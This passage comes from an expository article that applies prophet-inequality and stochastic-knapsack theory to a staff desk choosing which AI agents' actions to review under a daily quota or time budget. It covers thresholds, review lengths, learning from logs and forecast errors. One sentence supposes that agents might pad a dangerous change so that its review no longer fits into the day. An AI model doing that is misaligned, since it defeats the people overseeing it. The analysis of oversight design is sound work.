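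The bound is also weak when some level is rare or the largest value is huge, and both are likely among the actions of AI agents. A better proof would not fix the problem with rare levels, because they can make the regret itself large. Arlotto and Gurvich report an example by Robert Kleinberg with 10,000 actions, of which 46% are worth 3, 2% are worth 2 and 52% are worth 1. The regret is highest with a budget of 4,700 reviews. On average the 3s use 4,600 of them, but the number of 3s varies by about 50 in either direction, so the staff can't tell until late in the day how many of the 2s they will be able to review. If the middle level becomes rarer at a suitable rate as the stream gets longer, the regret grows without limit.

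Harm estimates in dollars vary continuously rather than falling into a few fixed levels. Bray (2019), in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, studied values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and found that the regret grows very slowly instead of staying constant, and is at most ln(n + 1)/8. As the stream gets longer, the staff make more mistakes close to the cutoff, but each mistake loses less. When the quota is a fixed fraction of the stream, the chance of a mistake on one action and the resulting loss are both around 1/√n, so the expected loss per action is about 1/n, and these losses add up to a logarithm.

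Bray's bound holds even for a rule that anyone could run by hand:

review the action if v > 1 − (reviews left)/(actions left).

With 50 reviews for 1,000 actions, the first threshold is 0.95. The prophet collects 48.73 on average, and the rule loses at most 0.87, so it gets at least 98% of the prophet's value. Alaei's bound allows a loss of 6.7 on the same stream. With ten times as many actions and reviews, the allowed loss rises to 21.7 under Alaei's bound but only to 1.2 under Bray's.

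These better figures require i.i.d. values, whereas the ratio holds for any independent values and is also more informative when the quota is very small.

### Patience depends on the shape of the risks

The dynamic program gives the value of the best rule, but a manager may also want to know when the reviews will be used. Pokharel and colleagues ask this about caseworkers with a limited number of overrides. In their model, two households arrive in each period and one place is available. The default gives the place to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit from the place, or zero if it would benefit less. When the benefits are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the gain is zero half of the time.

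The caseworker sees the gain and then decides whether to use an override. This is the review problem with the gain from an override in place of the harm a review averts. The optimal threshold is the same difference, V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1). Their V also includes the welfare that the default produces anyway, but this cancels in the subtraction.

In their main theorem, a household's benefit is a + s·X, where X has a fixed distribution, a shifts it and s stretches it. The theorem shows that, for any number of periods and overrides left, the probability that the caseworker should override does not depend on a or s. The shift drops out because the gain is a difference between two benefits. For the stretch, the proof works backwards from the end. With no periods left, an override is worth nothing. If the value of holding overrides is proportional to s with τ−1 periods left, then both options in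 the decision with τ periods left are proportional to s, and so is the value of holding overrides at that point. When all the gains double, the threshold doubles too, so the caseworker overrides in the same cases.

The argument about scale works for any distribution of values, so it also applies to a review desk. If a company overestimates every harm by a factor of ten and computes its thresholds from the same estimates, its staff will still review the right actions. An error that inflates the estimates for only one kind of action does change which actions they review.

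The remaining factor is the shape of the distribution. The simplest case has two periods and one override. An override saved for the second period is worth the average gain, so the caseworker should use it in the first period only if the gain then is above average. Under a fat-tailed distribution, a few enormous gains pull the average up, so most gains fall below it. In the simulations, the caseworker overrides in the first period 34.5% of the time when households' benefits are nearly equal, 20% of the time under a fairly fat-tailed lognormal distribution, and 0.6% of the time under an extreme one. With 20 periods and five overrides, fat tails lead the caseworker to use most of the overrides in the final periods.

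Pokharel and colleagues associate thin tails with early, routine spending, but in their examples spending is only slightly higher early on. With 20 periods and a thin-tailed distribution, the rate of spending is almost constant. In the two-period case with nearly equal benefits, the caseworker overrides 34.5% of the time in the first period and about 33% in the second.

The harm from agents' actions probably has a fat tail, since most commands are trivial and a few could destroy a database. A desk with a handful of reviews should therefore be slow to use them, and a manager shouldn't mistake three of five reviews left in the afternoon for idleness. The effect should be weaker with 50 reviews, because rules based on the ratio of reviews to actions, which are close to optimal for large i.i.d. streams, use reviews at a fairly even pace. Waiting also bunches reviews near the end of the day, which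 is a problem if reviewers tire. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that tools should show workers the value of waiting as well as which cases need attention. For a review desk, that could mean displaying the current threshold next to each action's estimated harm.

### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with placement records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers sent each household either to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers had no formal scoring rule, the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a small decision tree that predicts the placement from 34 facts about the household. They counted an override whenever the caseworker chose a different placement from the one the tree predicted.

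The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months. The odds were 30% lower in November, 41% lower in December and 29% lower in June.

This looks like people using a fresh quota early, as the model predicts for thin-tailed gains. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday, and budgets and reporting cycles restart in October. A busier Monday alone would not raise the share of placements that depart from usual practice, but a different mix of cases would, for instance if households that waited through the weekend arrive in worse condition. The researchers can't separate these explanations with their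 data, and they present the calendar results only as descriptive.

The reconstructed baseline adds to the doubt, because some apparent overrides must be errors of the decision tree. If the tree were equally reliable on every day of the week, these errors would blur a real pattern but not create a false one. That again assumes a stable mix of cases. The size of the Monday effect is another reason for caution, since a 24% increase in the odds is large compared with the small early tilt in the simulations.

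The evidence on capacity fits the model somewhat better. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would refuse a place there to a household that would normally have got one were 19% lower. In the model, vacant places lower the threshold for an override, just as a larger budget would. But almost any theory in which scarcity affects judgment predicts this, and Pokharel and colleagues call it a consistency check. The study didn't observe a quota of overrides, so it can't show whether people ration one well.

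### Agents with a limited number of checks

*When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that does impose a hard quota, though on fact checks by software agents rather than on human reviews. The agents had standing instructions, such as releasing an order once a supplier's portal showed that it had passed inspection. Each look at the portal used up part of a fixed allowance for a simulated week.

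They trained two policies with the same inputs and the same simple model. The myopic policy learned from a teacher that chose the best checks for the present moment. The sequential policy learned from a teacher that, like a prophet, saw the whole week in advance and planned the best schedule, though the policy had no foresight when it ran. The sequential policy did better when 10 or 21 checks were allowed each week. With 31 or 42, the two policies were identical because there were enough checks for everything useful.

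The gains were small. With an allowance of 21 checks, the sequential policy improved a quality score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.004. The improvement was 0.008 when Di and colleagues added 21 more events to watch for without changing the allowance. A third policy, which also judged each check only by its immediate use, ran out of checks in all 30 test weeks. After running out, it missed a total of 544 useful opportunities with an allowance of 10 and 277 with an allowance of 21.

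## Reviews that take different amounts of time

A reviewer can clear a package installation in a minute, while a database migration may take an hour. The staff's budget is then measured in minutes instead of reviews, and the guarantee is lower. With 50 equal reviews, the staff are guaranteed 86% of the prophet's value. If a single review can take up the whole budget, the best rule in this section guarantees about 32%.

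Write B for the budget in minutes and s_t for the time a review of action t takes. The staff may review any set of actions that satisfies the knapsack constraint

s_1·x_1 + … + s_n·x_n ≤ B.

Each action has a value v_t and a review time s_t, drawn together from a known distribution, and the staff see both before deciding whether to review it. Value and time may be correlated within one action, since a large change is often both riskier and slower to check, but the pairs for different actions must be independent. The prophet knows every pair in advance and picks the most valuable set of actions that can be reviewed in the B minutes available. If every review takes B/k minutes, the problem reduces to the daily quota of k reviews.

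### Where value per minute misleads

Choosing reviews by value per minute, v_t/s_t, can lose most of the available value. Suppose 60 minutes remain, and a one-minute review worth 1 arrives before a 60-minute review worth 10. The first is worth 1 per minute and the second only 1/6. But staff who do the first have 59 minutes left and can't do the second, so they end up with 1 instead of 10. If the long review were worth 59, it would still rank lower, and staff who followed the ranking would get 1/59 of the available value.

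Ranking by value per minute fails here because a review must be done in full or not at all. A prophet who ranked this way would make the same mistake, so lack of foresight is not the cause. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026) notes that ranking by value per unit of size is optimal for a fractional knapsack, where one can take part of an item for part of its value. If reviews could be divided this way, the staff would do the short review and 59/60 of the long one, for a total value of 10.83.

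If reviews can be divided, the staff could also secure half of the prophet's value. *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra, 2026) gives a short argument for a single budget, which carries over to reviews. The staff aim to give each action half the share of a review that the prophet gives it on average. The prophet's reviews fill at most the whole budget, so the staff's reviews fill at most half of it on average, which leaves at least half free on average when the next action arrives. If a share f of the budget is free, the staff can do at least a share f of any review that would fit into an empty day, so they can always keep to their plan.

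The last step fails when reviews must be done whole. If 30 of the 60 minutes are free every day, half the budget is free on average, but the staff can never do a 60-minute review. Splitting the review usually doesn't help, since reading half of a migration script may avert none of the harm.

The backward calculation from the earlier sections still gives the best rule when the staff know the order of arrival. Let J_t(m) be the expected value of having m minutes left just before action t arrives. The staff should review an action that fits if

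v_t ≥ J_{t+1}(m) − J_{t+1}(m − s_t).

The right-hand side is the expected value lost by using the minutes, and it need not be proportional to their number. In the example, suppose the long review arrives only with probability q. Having 60 minutes left is then worth 10q and having 59 is worth nothing, so using the first minute loses 10q and using the other 59 loses nothing more. The staff should take the short review only if q is at most 0.1. For an eight-hour budget and 1,000 actions, the calculation involves about 480,000 values, which is easy for a computer, but it doesn't show how much worse than the prophet the staff might do.

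### A price per minute, or one long review

In *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2016) proved what they believed to be the first guarantee for items that must be taken whole or not at all. They treated long and short reviews separately.

For actions whose review needs at most half the budget, a fixed minimum value per minute works. This minimum, c, is two thirds of the prophet's expected value divided by the budget, c = ⅔ · E[OFF] / B. The reviewer checks every action that fits in the remaining time and is worth at least c·s_t. If the prophet averts $9,000 on average with a 60-minute budget, c is $100 per minute.

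The proof follows the one for a single review, except that p is now the probability that the staff use at least half of their minutes. On those days they collect at least half the price of the budget, c·B/2. On the other days at least half of the budget stays free until the evening, so every action would have fitted when it arrived. As before, the staff therefore collect each action's surplus with probability at least 1 − p, and

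E[ALG] ≥ p · c·B/2 + (1 − p) · (E[OFF] − c·B) = ⅓ · E[OFF],

because both c·B/2 and E[OFF] − c·B equal a third of E[OFF].

A day's budget has room for at most one review that needs more than half of it. Choosing among these large reviews is therefore the single-review problem, and a threshold rule guarantees at least half the expected value that a prophet would get from them.

In the morning, the company calculates which of the two rules has the higher expected value and uses only that rule all day. The worst case is a tie, with three fifths of the prophet's value in short reviews and two fifths in long ones. The first rule then secures ⅓ × ⅗ = ⅕ of the prophet's value, and the second secures ½ × ⅖ = ⅕. In the example with the 60-minute review worth 10, the company would choose the threshold for long reviews and get the full 10.

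Staff who do only short reviews or only long ones all day can get half the value they would get from doing both. Suppose they have 60 minutes. A one-minute review worth $100 arrives, then two 31-minute reviews worth $100 each, and finally, with a 1% chance, a 60-minute review worth $10,000. Doing only short reviews yields $100. Doing only long ones also yields $100 on average, whether the staff take a 31-minute review or wait for the 60-minute one. Staff who take the one-minute review and one of the 31-minute reviews get $200.

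### Keeping the hour whole

Jiang and colleagues, in the paper that gave the constants for small quotas, found a rule that treats reviews of all lengths together. It raises the guarantee from 20% to

1/(3 + e⁻²) ≈ 31.9%.

It starts from a fractional relaxation, in which a planner has to keep to the budget only on average, like the stronger opponent used for those constants. In the last example, the planner gets about $390 and the prophet $298. The rule then works as follows.

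1. Before the day starts, the company solves the relaxation. The solution says, for each possible pair of value and time, with what probability the planner would review such an action. With one budget this amounts to a cutoff in value per minute, so the ranking that failed as a rule for the staff is still the right one for the planner.
2. When an action arrives, the staff toss a coin with that probability. If it comes up heads, the action becomes a candidate. The candidates need at most B minutes a day on average, and their average total value equals the planner's.
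3. The staff consider all the ways the day could have gone so far and how many minutes they would have used in each. Among the cases in which the candidate still fits, they mark those with the most minutes used, until the marked cases have a total probability of 31.9%. If today is one of the marked cases, they review the candidate. (A coin toss settles cases on the boundary.)
4. They update the probabilities for the minutes used and wait for the next action.

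Every candidate therefore gets a review with probability 31.9%, whatever its value, and the staff collect 31.9% of the planner's total. This is at least 31.9% of the prophet's total.

Step 3 is unusual because the staff are readiest to review when the day is already nearly full, whereas under Alaei's rule for equal reviews they are readiest when they have used little of the quota. Suppose three 15-minute reviews are certain to arrive, followed by a 60-minute review that has a 25% chance of arriving. The staff do the first short review on 31.9% of days. The rule puts the second and third on the same days, which leaves the full hour free on the other 68.1%. In effect, the staff choose at random each morning whether to do the short reviews or save the whole hour for a long one. If they instead gave each short review to days that were still empty, they would use part of the hour on 95.7% of days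 and would almost never have room for the long review.

The constant comes from a stream that is hard for every rule. The budget is again 60 minutes. A very short review always arrives first. It is followed by many possible reviews of just over 30 minutes. Each is unlikely to arrive, but about two do on an average day. The last possible review needs the full hour and has a tiny probability of arriving. Suppose the staff want to give every candidate the same chance γ.

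- No two of the half-hour reviews fit into one day, so the staff need a share 2γ of days for them.
- The very short review can share those days, but on e⁻², or 13.5%, of days no half-hour review arrives. That leaves a share γ·e⁻² of days with only the very short review.
- For the full-hour review, a share γ of days must still be empty at the end.

These shares can't add up to more than 1, so γ·(3 + e⁻²) ≤ 1. Jiang and colleagues show that an adversary can choose values for which no other way of treating the candidates does better, and that their rule achieves the largest γ this allows, 1/(3 + e⁻²), on every stream. They also use a stream similar to the four-action example above to show that rules that use only long reviews or only short ones can't guarantee more than 25% of the planner's value.

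The 31.9% guarantee is therefore the best possible against the planner. A better guarantee may exist against the prophet, who is weaker, but it can't exceed one half, because the single-review problem is the special case in which every review uses the whole budget.

The rule is too cautious on many streams. In the example with three short reviews, if the long review arrives on a day that is still empty, the staff do it only 47% of the time, even though nothing else is coming. The rule has them skip it the rest of the time only so that every candidate has the same chance. Staff who can run the backward calculation would do the review. No rule beats that calculation on average, so it has the 31.9% guarantee too.

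A team of reviewers with separate budgets can have the same guarantee, even if the same action takes a database specialist ten minutes to review and a colleague an hour. The relaxation gives a probability for each pair of action and reviewer. When an action arrives, the company uses these probabilities to pick one reviewer at random, and only that reviewer applies steps 3 and 4.

The guarantee improves somewhat if value is proportional to review time, as when a company counts only the lines of code its staff have checked. A short review can't be very valuable then, so staff can favor early arrivals over late ones without losing much value. Jiang and colleagues use this approach to guarantee a team 35.6% of the planner's value, and show that no rule can guarantee more than 43.2%.

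### Why short reviews help

The hard streams all contain reviews that take up at least half of the budget. If the staff instead have eight hours and no review takes longer than five minutes, value per minute is an almost perfect guide to which actions to review. Someone who knew all the actions and reviewed them in order of value per minute, highest first, would leave less than five minutes unused, about 1% of the budget.

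As with equal reviews, the staff have to allow for chance. If the reviews above their cutoff take 480 minutes in total on average, the variance of the total is at most the longest review time multiplied by that average. With reviews of up to 5 minutes, the standard deviation is therefore at most √(5 × 480) ≈ 49 minutes, or 10% of the budget. With reviews of up to an hour, it could be as high as 170 minutes, or 35%.

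Planning to use slightly less than the full capacity handles most of this variation. Argue, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe the standard method in *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs*: solve the fractional relaxation, scale the solution down slightly, and decide whether to select each item by a separate random draw. When the capacity is large compared with each item, the selected items very probably fit and keep almost all of the value. Because the draws are separate, a review desk whose actions are independent could make each draw when the action arrives.

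Jiang and colleagues report that Alaei, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat proved in 2013 that staff can secure at least 1 − 1/√k of the prophet's expected value if no review takes more than 1/k of the time budget. For an eight-hour day, the guarantee is about 90% if reviews take up to five minutes and 75% if they take up to half an hour.

This suggests that a company could gain more from limiting the size of the changes its agents propose than from using a better rule. But if a change is divided, the values of its parts may not add up to the value of the whole, and agents might learn to pad a dangerous change until its review no longer fits into the day.

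### When the staff learn the time only during the review

The 31.9% guarantee requires the staff to know the review time when they decide. A company can estimate it from the length of a change, but a ten-line change may take longer than estimated if the reviewer finds that it touches the login system.

For short reviews, the bound of 1 − 1/√k holds even if the staff learn each review's length only after committing to it. In that case they go back to favoring days with plenty of time left, as they do when all reviews take the same time.

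However, the benchmark has to change from a prophet to a planner who doesn't know the review times in advance. Suppose 960 actions are worth $100 each, and each review takes one minute or nine minutes with equal probability. Staff who can't tell which reviews are quick finish about 96 in eight hours. A prophet who knows the times picks the quick ones and finishes nearly 480. No rule the staff could follow would get 90% of that, so the bound can't hold against the prophet.

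When a single review might fill the whole budget, the staff can't be guaranteed any fixed share of what the planner with an average budget achieves. Suppose 60 actions arrive on a day with 60 minutes for review, and each review takes one minute with probability 99% and the full hour otherwise. If the staff may not start a review that they might be unable to finish, they do one review and stop, because the next might need 60 minutes and at most 59 are left. The average review takes 1.6 minutes, so the planner does about 38. As the day gets longer and full-day reviews get correspondingly rarer, the staff's share falls toward zero.

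For an eight-hour budget, the results so far give these guarantees:

| Longest possible review | Time known on arrival | Time learned during the review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 32% | none |

The zero in the last row depends on the ban on unfinished reviews. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) defines the stochastic knapsack without such a ban. The decision-maker keeps selecting items until their total size exceeds the budget, and only the items that fit count. Under that definition, the staff in the example keep starting reviews until time runs out, and finish about 45 of the 60 on average.

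The penalty for an overrun also matters. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) compares a version of the problem in which an overrun forfeits only the last item with a risky version in which it forfeits everything. Suppose two reviews are worth $100 each, the first always fits, and there is a 70% chance of finishing both. Starting both is worth $170 on average in the first version and $140 in the risky one. A desk faces something like the risky version when a release can ship only if the staff have checked every part by the deadline.

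A company could also set a time limit for each review. With a two-minute limit, the staff in the example would finish about 59 of the 60 reviews. But the unfinished reviews may be the ones where the reviewer has found something odd, so letting those actions run by default would be unwise.

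## Risk estimated from past logs

In practice, a company has to set its thresholds from a log of past actions, which records the estimated value v_t of every action, reviewed or not. A surprisingly short log is enough if the agents still behave as they did when they produced it, but even a long log can be nearly useless if their behavior has changed.

### One past value for each action

In the afternoon example, the staff have one review left and 200 actions to come. Suppose the company has one logged value for each action, drawn from the same distribution as that action's value. For tonight's release, this could be the value of last night's release. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg prove in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* that one logged value per action is enough for the full guarantee of one half. The staff use the largest of the 200 logged values as their threshold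 and review the first action whose value exceeds it.

The proof uses a symmetry between the logged value and today's value. Both are drawn from the same distribution, so we can treat them as two draws made in advance, with a fair coin deciding which one goes into the log. Suppose the two draws are $900 and $200 for a database change, and $500 and $300 for a package installation. Tossing one coin for each action gives four equally likely cases. In the table, if both of today's actions exceed the threshold, the one with the smaller value is assumed to arrive first.

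| In the log | Today | Threshold | Prophet | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900, $500 | $200, $300 | $900 | $300 | $0 |
| $900, $300 | $200, $500 | $900 | $500 | $0 |
| $200, $500 | $900, $300 | $500 | $900 | $900 |
| $200, $300 | $900, $500 | $300 | $900 | $500 |

The prophet averages $650 and the staff $350, or 54%.

For 200 actions, sort all 400 draws from largest to smallest as W_1, W_2, and so on, and go down the list until some action appears for the second time, at position j. The draws above position j belong to different actions, so their coins are independent. The prophet gets W_1 if it falls on today (probability ½), W_2 if W_1 is in the log and W_2 falls on today (¼), and so on. If every draw above position j is in the log, then W_j falls on today, because its partner is one of them. Averaged over the coins,

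OFF = W_1/2 + W_2/4 + … + W_{j−1}/2^{j−1} + W_j/2^{j−1}.

The staff get W_1 if it falls on today and W_2 is in the log (¼), because W_2 is then the threshold. They get at least W_2 if W_1 and W_2 fall on today and W_3 is in the log (⅛), and so on. If every draw above position j falls on today, the threshold is W_j and they get at least W_{j−1}. So

ALG ≥ W_1/4 + W_2/8 + … + W_{j−2}/2^{j−1} + W_{j−1}/2^{j−1}.

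The staff's average is at least half of the prophet's. The two sums differ only at the end, where the staff have W_{j−1}/2^{j−1} and half of the prophet's average has (W_{j−1} + W_j)/2^j, which is no larger. The calculation counts only the smallest value above the threshold for the staff, so the guarantee holds in any order of arrival.

Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set*, shows that multiplying the threshold by any constant other than 1 destroys the guarantee, so a cautious company can't lower it even a little and keep the guarantee. Suppose reviewing a permission change is worth $1,000 every day, and reviewing the release is worth $10 million on 1% of days and nothing otherwise. The prophet averages $100,990. On most days the largest logged value is $1,000, which ties with the permission change. A coin toss breaks the tie, so the staff save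 the review for the release about half of the time. They average $50,495, exactly half of the prophet's value. If the company halves the threshold, the staff review the permission change almost every day and average $1,990, or 2% of the prophet's value. Raising the threshold also fails. If the company doubles it, an action that is worth $1,000 every day never reaches the $2,000 threshold, so the staff never review it.

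Logs also have gaps. *Prophet Inequality from Samples* (2024) cites a proof that if each action has a logged value only with probability p, the best possible guarantee is p/(p + 1), or 44% when p is 80%. The result assumes that the gaps are random, but at a real company they are probably concentrated in new kinds of action. The same paper reports that with many reviews, one logged value per action is close to optimal. *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* (2023) reports that one logged value per action guarantees 63.5% for a single review if the actions arrive in random order.

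### When all actions share one distribution

If the values are i.i.d., every logged value and every action already seen today carries information about the actions still to come. The staff can therefore have a guarantee even without a log, though a longer log raises the guarantee for a single review.

| Logged values, with n actions to come | Guarantee | No rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
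| None | 1/e ≈ 36.8% | 36.8% |
| n − 1 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2% | 69.3% |
| A large multiple of n | close to 74.5% | 74.5% |

The rule for the first row comes from the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and wants to hire the best one. The staff let a share 1/e of the actions pass, which is 73 of 200, and then review the first action that is more dangerous than all earlier ones. To see where 1/e comes from, let the observation period be a share τ of the day and suppose the day's most dangerous action arrives at time t, after that period. The staff still have their review if the most dangerous of the earlier actions arrived during the observation period, which has probability τ/t. Averaging over the arrival time gives

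∫_τ^1 (τ/t) dt = τ · ln(1/τ),

which is largest at τ = 1/e, where it equals 1/e. An action's arrival time doesn't depend on its value, so the staff also collect at least 1/e of the prophet's value on average.

This argument leaves out whatever the staff collect when they miss the most dangerous action, but *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) proves that counting it doesn't raise the guarantee. The proof is easiest to see with two actions, where a rule amounts to a probability p(x) of reviewing the first action when its value is x. The infinite list p(1), p(2), p(3), … must contain an infinite sublist of almost equal numbers. If an adversary uses only the values of x that appear in that sublist, the staff review the first action with nearly the same probability whatever its value, so seeing the value doesn't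 help them. For longer streams, the paper uses Ramsey's theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large structures, to find values on which a rule can respond only to whether an action is the largest so far. It then adds a value so rare and so large that almost nothing else counts, which reduces the staff's task to the secretary problem, where 1/e is the limit.

A log much shorter than the stream doesn't raise this limit for long streams. Partial knowledge of the distribution may not raise it either. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2020) shows that 1/e remains the limit even if the company has a finite list of possible distributions and knows how likely each one is. A company would be in this position if it knew how each version of an agent behaves but not which version is running today. Its list would usually be short, though, and the proof leaves open whether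 a short list allows a better guarantee.

With n − 1 logged values, the staff compare the first action with the largest of them and review it if it is larger. If not, they add its value to the set, remove a value at random, and compare the next action with the largest value in the new set. Correa and colleagues prove that each new set behaves like n − 1 fresh draws. Each action the staff reach is therefore the largest of n draws with probability 1/n, and reviewed actions have the same average value as the prophet's choice. The guarantee is the probability that the staff use the review, which is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or at least 63.2%.

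To get close to 74.5%, Rubinstein and colleagues take the best rule for a known distribution and estimate its thresholds from the log. If a threshold should be the level that 1% of actions exceed, they use a value slightly above that level in the log, so that errors rarely make the threshold too low. The number of logged values needed grows only in proportion to n, but with the error parameter at 0.1, their proof requires about 2.8 million logged values for each future action. *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* cites a later bound for a guarantee of 0.745 − ε, in which the number of logged values per future action grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Ignoring constants, about 100 days of logs would be enough to come within one percentage point of 74.5%.

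The secretary rule extends to a quota of k reviews, and Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues gave a simple version in 2007. With 50 reviews for 1,000 actions, the staff let the first 368 pass and keep a running list of the 50 largest values seen. When a later action makes the list, it displaces the smallest entry, and the staff review the action only if that entry dates from the observation period. There are only 50 such entries, so the reviews can't run out. Each of the day's 50 most dangerous actions makes the list when it arrives, and the entry it displaces dates from the observation period with probability τ/t, as before. The staff therefore review each of them with probability about 1/e.

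For a large quota k, a 2005 rule by Robert Kleinberg has a better guarantee. It splits the day near the middle and runs the same procedure on the first half with a quota of k/2. For the second half, it uses the (k/2)-th largest value from the first half as the threshold. It guarantees 1 − 5/√k, which is 50% for 100 reviews and 90% for 2,500. For 50 reviews it guarantees only 29%, which is less than the simpler rule does.

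### A forecast that is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the log and today's stream come from the same distributions. This may no longer be true after an update to the agents, so the company's forecast could be wrong. A common measure of the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Dütting and Kesselheim (2019) studied such errors in *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors*. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the forecast for each action is within ε of the truth, a fixed threshold loses at most nε. Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2023) recover a version of this bound with a short argument in *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance*. At a distance of ε, one can draw a forecast value and a real value together so that they differ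 with probability at most ε. The forecast stream and the real stream then differ somewhere with probability at most nε. The threshold collects the same value from both streams unless they differ, in which case it loses at most 1, the largest possible value of a single review.

For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 1, the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. In practice the guarantee disappears at a much smaller ε, because the worst action on an average day is far below the largest possible value. Suppose 200 actions remain, a review can be worth up to $100,000, and the expected maximum is $4,000. The prophet's average can also shift by nε, so the guarantee is ½ · E[OFF] − 1.5 · nε. On the scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.02 − 300ε, which reaches zero when ε is one in 15,000, and no company can check its forecasts that precisely for every kind of action.

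*Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) shows that for i.i.d. values, a forecast error of order 1/n can reduce the best possible guarantee to hardly more than 1/e, which the staff could have had without a forecast.

For the proof, suppose the forecast says that every action is harmless, so all the values are zero. In reality, ten actions in 1,000 are harmful, and their values come from a distribution that the company doesn't know. The total variation distance between the forecast and reality is only 0.01. The staff can ignore the harmless actions, which leaves about ten harmful ones, and the forecast contains no information about how their values compare. The staff therefore face the problem with an unknown distribution, and its limit of 1/e applies approximately. The adversary needs more harmful actions to bring the limit closer to 1/e, but the number needed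 doesn't grow with the length of the stream. With 100,000 actions, ten harmful ones give the same limit at a distance of 0.0001.

A forecast can be right about 99% of actions and still be useless, because most of the value of reviewing comes from the few harmful actions, which have little effect on the total variation distance. This could easily happen at a company that runs a new agent but whose logs come from an older one that never did damage. A single day's log from the new agent would raise the guarantee to 63%, so the company should prefer a short recent log to a long old one.

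### Hedging between trust and distrust

A company that doesn't know whether its forecast is right can choose a rule that does reasonably well either way. A rule is α-consistent if it secures a share α of the prophet's value when the forecast is correct, and β-robust if it secures a share β under any forecast. For a single review and i.i.d. values, the best rule for a known distribution is 74.5%-consistent but has zero robustness. If the forecast values are far too low, for instance, the rule can use the review on the first routine action. The secretary rule ignores the forecast and is 36.8%-consistent and 36.8%-robust.

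Kehne and Kesselheim combine the two approaches in a three-phase rule, which works as follows for 200 actions and a robustness of 30%.

1. The staff let the first 34 actions pass.
2. Up to action 123, they review an action if it is the most dangerous so far and also exceeds a level from the forecast. This is the level that, under the forecast, one action a day exceeds on average.
3. After that, they review any action that is the most dangerous so far.

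If the forecast level is far too low, it makes no difference in the second phase, and the staff are following the secretary rule with an observation period of 34 actions. If the level is far too high, they review nothing in the second phase, and the observation period is 123 actions. These are 17% and 61% of the stream, and τ · ln(1/τ) is 0.30 for both. Errors in between do no worse. If the forecast is right, the level is a good threshold, and the rule guarantees

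β + e^{−τ₁} − e^{−τ₂},

where β is the robustness and τ₁ and τ₂ are the times at which the first two phases end. The alternative is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to trust the forecast.

| Guarantee under any forecast | Coin toss, correct forecast | Three phases, correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.5% | 63% |
| 20% | 54% | 66% |
| 30% | 44% | 60% |
| 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |

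A company that wants 30% robustness can raise its guarantee under a correct forecast from 44% to 60% by using three phases. If it needs little robustness, it does best to choose randomly between a three-phase rule and the best rule for a known distribution.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, independently found a similar rule. Their threshold falls during the second phase instead of staying constant, and they compute the resulting guarantee numerically. They also study a different goal, maximizing the probability of reviewing the day's most dangerous action. The best possible probability is 58% with a known distribution and 36.8% without one, and they prove that no rule achieves both.

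Kehne and Kesselheim prove the same for the average value, so no rule is both 74.5%-consistent and 36.8%-robust. On the hardest stream for a known distribution, the staff can reach 74.5% only if they usually accept a high value that arrives early. An adversary can make such values more common and add a few much larger ones later in the day. When the first high value arrives, the staff can't tell which stream they face. But the proven loss of consistency is only a few billionths, so rules much better than the current ones may exist.

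The first phase is hard to defend in practice. If the third action of the afternoon would delete the production database, the staff let it run. The theorem requires this because no trustworthy forecast rules out a far worse action later. A real company usually knows that hardly anything could be worse than losing that database, and it should use this knowledge even though the model leaves it out.

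The fallback of 1/e also disappears when the actions have different distributions and arrive in a fixed order. The secretary rule works because the early actions are a fair sample of the whole day. With a fixed order and a forecast that can be completely wrong, the staff may learn nothing about the later actions from the early ones. For example, the values might rise a thousandfold with each action and then drop to zero at a point that the staff can't predict. They can do little better than choose one of the n positions at random, which gets them 1/n of the prophet's value, or 0.5% for 200 actions. Kehne and Kesselheim conclude that the robustness of any rule in this setting is at most of order 1/n. With an accurate log of one value per action, the guarantee in the same setting is one half. If a company can shuffle its queue, the 1/e fallback returns even when the actions have different distributions.

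### Predicting the worst action of the day

Sometimes the distributions are sound and the company also has a hint about today, such as a release calendar showing that a payment change is due. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) models such a hint as a prediction of the day's largest value. The prediction never exceeds the true maximum and is at least a fraction α of it. The actions may have different distributions and arrive in a fixed order.

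The staff compute a base threshold T in the morning and use the higher of T and the prediction as their threshold. The usual choices of T waste the prediction. Suppose the permission change is worth 1, and the release is worth 110 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Setting T to half the expected maximum gives 1.045, so the staff never review the permission change, even when a perfect prediction shows that the release is harmless. On average, they get only 53% of the prophet's value.

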